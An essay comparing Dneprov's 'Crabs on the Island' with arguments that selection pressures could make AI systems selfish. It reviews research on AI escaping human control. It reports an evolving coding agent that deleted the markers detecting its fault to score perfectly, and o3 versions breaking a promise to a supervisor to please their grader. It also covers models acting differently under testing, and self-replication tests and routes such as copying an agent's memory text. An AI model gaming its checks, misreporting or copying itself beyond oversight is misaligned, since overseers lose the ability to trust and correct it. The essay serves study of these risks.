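Writers on AI risk seem to have rarely used "Crabs on the Island". The fullest discussion in English, *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, is part of a history of self-copying machines. In Russia, Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023) observe that science fiction had already touched on many of the problems AI researchers raised between 2000 and 2020. Dneprov's story would be a good example, but people who want a fable about AI usually pick the paperclip maximizer or the sorcerer's apprentice.

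Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose axe turns one enchanted broom into two. The essay adds that Darwin's theory makes the tale more frightening, because some copies will be better than others at evading the people trying to destroy them. This cannot happen with the apprentice's brooms, which are all alike, but it could happen with Cookling's crabs, since those with broken receivers would keep running after every stop signal. Dneprov's story therefore fits the modern worry better than the usual fable does. But few people have argued for the analogy with AI, and its strength depends on how closely the crabs resemble AI systems.

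### Hendrycks's three conditions

The argument closest to Dneprov's plot comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, none of which requires genes or living things. Individuals must vary, traits must carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants must spread more than others.

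| Condition | On the island | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Each crab is an imperfect copy of its builder | Companies build different models and adapt them to different jobs |
| Retention | A crab copies its own body, faults included | New models reuse earlier code, data and designs, and may learn from an earlier model's output |
| Unequal spread | Crabs that win metal build more crabs | Firms and users run more copies of the systems that serve them best |

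The crabs and AI systems differ most in how they multiply. A crab that wins metal builds the next crab itself, while an AI system usually spreads because somebody decides to install it.

Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that help a system spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs. This behaviour is selfish because people lose some control over the new systems' internal workings. Dneprov's crabs are also selfish in this sense, even though they are unaware of Cookling.

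Evolution sometimes produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that its usual causes would work between AIs and people. Ants in a colony, for example, are close relatives, so an ant that helps the colony spreads its own genes, whereas people and programs aren't related. Hendrycks also expects competition to weaken safety measures, because a company that holds back a profitable system can lose customers to one that doesn't. Even if some developers build considerate AIs, inconsiderate ones might become more influential.

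Lewontin's conditions are very easy to meet. Even recipes meet them, since they vary, cooks pass them on, and some spread more than others. The conditions therefore establish only that some selection will take place, which need not be dangerous. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on the further claim that competition will reward traits that harm people, and critics have focused on that claim.

### Domestic animals and feral ones

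The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts in a post called *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks's paper alarmed him, and that he recruited Simon Friederich, a philosopher more worried about AI than he was, to help look for a flaw. In their reply, which has the same title, they accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think it resembles domestication much more than life in the wild. Dog breeders have used thousands of generations of selection to make wolves friendlier. Developers can likewise select for obedience and harmlessness, and most customers would pay for both.

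Boudry and Friederich make one large exception. They agree that the danger would be grave if AIs went feral, reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision. Cookling's crabs live this way from their first night on the beach. On this view, the story describes a real danger but has little to do with a company deciding which model to release.

Domestication is only partly reassuring. Breeders gave pugs the flat faces that buyers liked, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Similarly, if users prefer an AI that flatters them, a company that selects for what users prefer will produce one that does, even if the company never loses control of it. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe, which is a problem if an AI behaves differently when it is being tested.

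A second reply to Hendrycks is that AI models can be copied exactly. A company can check that two files of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are identical. The model does not wear out, and its copies do not become different from one another as the crabs do. This removes the source of variation Cookling relied on, but companies introduce plenty of variation by training new versions. Exact copying also preserves harmful traits as faithfully as useful ones, even though it gives developers more control.

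The third reply is that firms and states can change what competition rewards, whereas the crabs cannot agree to leave each other's batteries alone. Suppose a safer model costs 10 per cent more to run. That is a disadvantage in an open market, but if a government bans models that fail a safety test, and the cheaper model fails, the safer one becomes the fitter. Hendrycks also recommends regulation and other institutions that reward cooperation, so the disagreement is about how likely governments are to act in time. Agreement is hardest between rival states, because each may suspect the other of cheating.

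### AI that people evolve on purpose

Since 2025 this dispute has had more concrete examples, as several groups now use language models to vary and select programs, including those that run AI agents. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own software. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions as possible parents for later ones. Over 80 rounds, its score on a standard set of software repair tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout, and only the code around it evolved, such as the tools for editing files.

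One line of agents had to reduce a fault in which an agent reported using a tool it had never run. A version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the fault. The researchers discovered this because, unlike Cookling, they kept a record of every change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine differs from the crabs, which change through copying errors, because an intelligent process proposes its changes and they are inherited exactly. Both differences should make it evolve faster. A language model that reads the code and the list of failures can propose a change with a reasonable chance of working, so it may need dozens of attempts where random errors would need millions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian, Lamarckian and "agent-directed" evolution in AI. An agent that edits its own successor is an example of agent-directed evolution,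 while the crabs fall between Darwinian and Lamarckian.

Other experiments evolve only text. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolves the prompts, or written instructions, for language models operating in a simulated market, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two agents with identical weights can therefore still differ in ways that selection can act on, which further weakens the argument from exact copying.

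The 2026 article *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* gives the most direct modern version of Dneprov's fear. Biologists use "major transition" for changes on the scale of the first cells or the first many-celled bodies. The article treats AI that people breed as less dangerous than an "ecosystem" in which AI systems produce their own variation and selection with no outside control. It predicts cheating, parasitism and deception in such an ecosystem, and says these appear reliably even in very simple systems. The parasites in Ray's Tierra support that claim.

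Boudry answered in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that evolvable AI is "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat. *The threat of evolvable AI is too grave to be left to intuition* is the reply to Boudry. Both sides would worry about an AI ecosystem that escaped human control. They disagree mainly about how near that is and whether competition between companies could gradually lead to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is clearly domesticated, because people own the computers, write the test and can delete the archive.

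### Selection among answers

Selection also happens inside a single AI company before it releases anything. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several answers to a question, and a grader, usually another program, scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The population consists of possible answers, and each answer's share is the probability that the model will give it.

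Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that this process obeys the Price equation, with fitness replaced by a ratio:

ω = probability of the answer after a training step / probability before it

If answers with some trait tend to have a high ω, the trait spreads, even if the grader never checks for it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to Belyaev's foxes, which were bred for tameness but also developed floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

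They tested the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The grader rewarded correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. In different runs the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and control runs had no hints. Each run lasted 100 training steps, with 16 new problems per step and eight answers to each problem. To measure how much the model had come to rely on hints, the researchers gave it 512 other problems twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether its answer followed the hint.

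Some of the models ended up following almost every wrong hint. This happened in one of three runs when the training hints were right half the time, and in two of three runs at both 75 and 90 per cent. It never happened at 10 or 25 per cent, or without hints. The control model got 99 per cent of the test problems right without a hint. The Price equation accounted for the average change in hint-following to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means the hint completely determines the answer.

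A hypothetical example shows how the habit can take over. Suppose a model copies the hint in half of its answers and is right 75 per cent of the time, and does the sum in the other half and is right 40 per cent of the time. If one training step makes every right answer 10 per cent more likely and wrong answers correspondingly less likely, copied answers rise from 50 to about 52 per cent of the total. Copying keeps becoming more common unless the model gets good at arithmetic first. This could explain why runs with the same settings ended so differently, if the model learned arithmetic soon enough in some runs but not in others.

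"Hitchhiking" may be the wrong word for this result, because copying a hint that is usually right does earn reward, whereas a fox's ears do nothing to make it tame. The habit is more like the small crabs' missing batteries, which were an advantage until sunset. Soubki and colleagues have a purer case of hitchhiking in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. They made a trait more common among good answers but gave it no effect on the reward, and it still spread. It declined when they made it more common among bad answers.

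They also tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity as it learned to solve word problems. The equation's estimates of each change correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. As on the island, the equation cannot forecast, because it requires the model from both before and after the training step. A developer could use it to notice an unwanted trait halfway through a run and then penalise that trait, but only if someone had thought to measure it, and nobody on the island was recording the crabs' batteries.

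### Learning what the grader wants

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general habit than copying hints. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what the model had learned about its grader.

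The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

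| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict, yet the model still chose what it predicted the grader would reward. In 14 coding tests that included harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation mark, the later versions also favoured the grader more on average, though the trend varied between tests. The preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers.

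Højmark and colleagues found a larger effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b that its trainers had deliberately taught to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These figures describe unreleased versions of o3, so they do not show how the public model behaved. Some models can also recognise the experiment. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, which makes a reassuring result difficult to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. This was one person's course project, but others can easily check it because Olmo is open. The result suggests that reinforcement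 learning does not always produce the habit.

The day before, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) had offered a theory of when to expect it. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

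If training includes a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in about 1 per cent of the training, while "find out what the grader wants" can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to predict that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is varied enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like dynamics" for the strategies a model uses in training, and finds that a correct but less general strategy can lose ground to a more general one.

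Testing the crabs in more places, such as on grass, in mud and against sentries, would probably have given Cookling a better saboteur, because a crab can't detect that anyone is testing it. A language model can learn about the tester, so extra tests may also strengthen its tendency to produce answers the tester likes.

### How training differs from a fight between machines

Training a model consists almost entirely of adjusting a single network containing billions of numbers, rather than making machines compete. For each number, the computer calculates which direction of change would make high-scoring answers more likely, then moves all the numbers slightly in those directions. Together, these directions are called the gradient. The gradient points towards a higher score, whereas a copying error on the island is as likely to shorten a leg as to lengthen it.

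A model's answers also all depend on the same set of numbers. When one crab wins a fight, the other crabs' designs don't change, but reinforcing one answer changes the probability of others, including answers the model has never given. That is a large part of why training can teach a general skill from a limited set of examples, and also why it can go wrong in unexpected places. In experiments published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Natural selection has no exact equivalent, though a similar effect appeared in foxes bred for tameness, some of which also developed floppy ears.

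A model in training also doesn't have to do anything to survive. A low score makes the model less likely to give the same answer again, but it doesn't destroy the model. Training rewards the model for protecting itself only if doing so helps the score, and the developers can stop at any point and go back to a saved version. The comparison with the island is therefore weakest on fighting and self-preservation, and strongest on the gap between the score and what its author wanted.

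### Can AI systems copy themselves?

A feral population of AIs would need to reproduce without help. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities this would require, such as obtaining computing power and staying in operation. With ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 groups, and in nine of the 20 when only the hardest version of each group was counted. The institute concluded that the models could do many of the separate steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves in the real world.

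By the end of 2025 the institute reported success rates of about 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. Current models are much more capable than the ones tested. But the tests measure whether a model can carry out the steps when asked, not whether it would try unasked, and a test environment has fewer defenders than a real company.

How easily a model can copy itself also depends on who holds its weights. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models could produce a running copy of themselves on a computer they already had access to, in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. Copying such a model takes little more than copying a file that anyone may download. A company's most advanced model is protected by security measures, and *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, adds that the size of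 the files is also an obstacle. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second.

The greater concern in the post is agents whose character and memory are stored in a small collection of text. A hundred kilobytes would cross the same connection in a hundredth of a second. An agent could copy this text elsewhere and run it on the same commercial model. The copy would inherit whatever the agent had written in its notes, which resembles inheritance among Dneprov's crabs. But the copies would depend on a company that can close their accounts, much as the self-copying workshop in a shed depends on whoever mails the castings.

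No AI system has closure in von Neumann's sense. An AI system can copy its software, but its chips come from factories it does not run, and someone has to pay for the electricity. A program can therefore spread through existing computers far faster than Cookling's crabs could build bodies, but it has to stop when it runs out of machines it can rent or break into.

### Where the analogy holds

The analogy is strongest for Cookling's central mistake, which was trusting a contest to pick what he would have picked. The arithmetic models are a small, well-measured example. The grader marked every answer correctly, but training still produced models that a wrong hint could mislead, because following hints happened to raise their scores during training. Developers of large models face the same problem with far more traits to watch.

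The parable does not fit artificial intelligence in how variation arises. Dneprov's crabs change by accident and need a very long time to become anything new, which makes his version more comforting. AI agents that rewrite their own code can improve in a few dozen rounds, and they are unlikely to lose a good design through bad copying.

The competition between the crabs only loosely matches competition between AI models. Chips are somewhat like the island's metal, since a company that retires one model can use its chips to run the next. But the retired model doesn't fight for them, and a manager decides where they go. If managers always had to choose whatever earned most in order to stay in business, their choices would begin to resemble the crabs' fights. The domestication reply answers this part of Hendrycks's argument least well.

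The crabs reproduce without supervision, which poorly describes the leading companies' models in 2026. The comparison would fit well if AI systems could keep themselves running and make altered copies of themselves on computers that nobody was watching. Openly available weights make this easier because their developers cannot recall them.

Cookling's death is the least useful part of the comparison, because the crabs have no information about him. The late version of o3, by contrast, could represent both what its developers wanted and what its grader would reward, and in most trials it broke its promise when it had learned that the grader would reward doing so. Removing what a model has learned about its grader is also harder than leaving behind the metal teeth that got Cookling killed.
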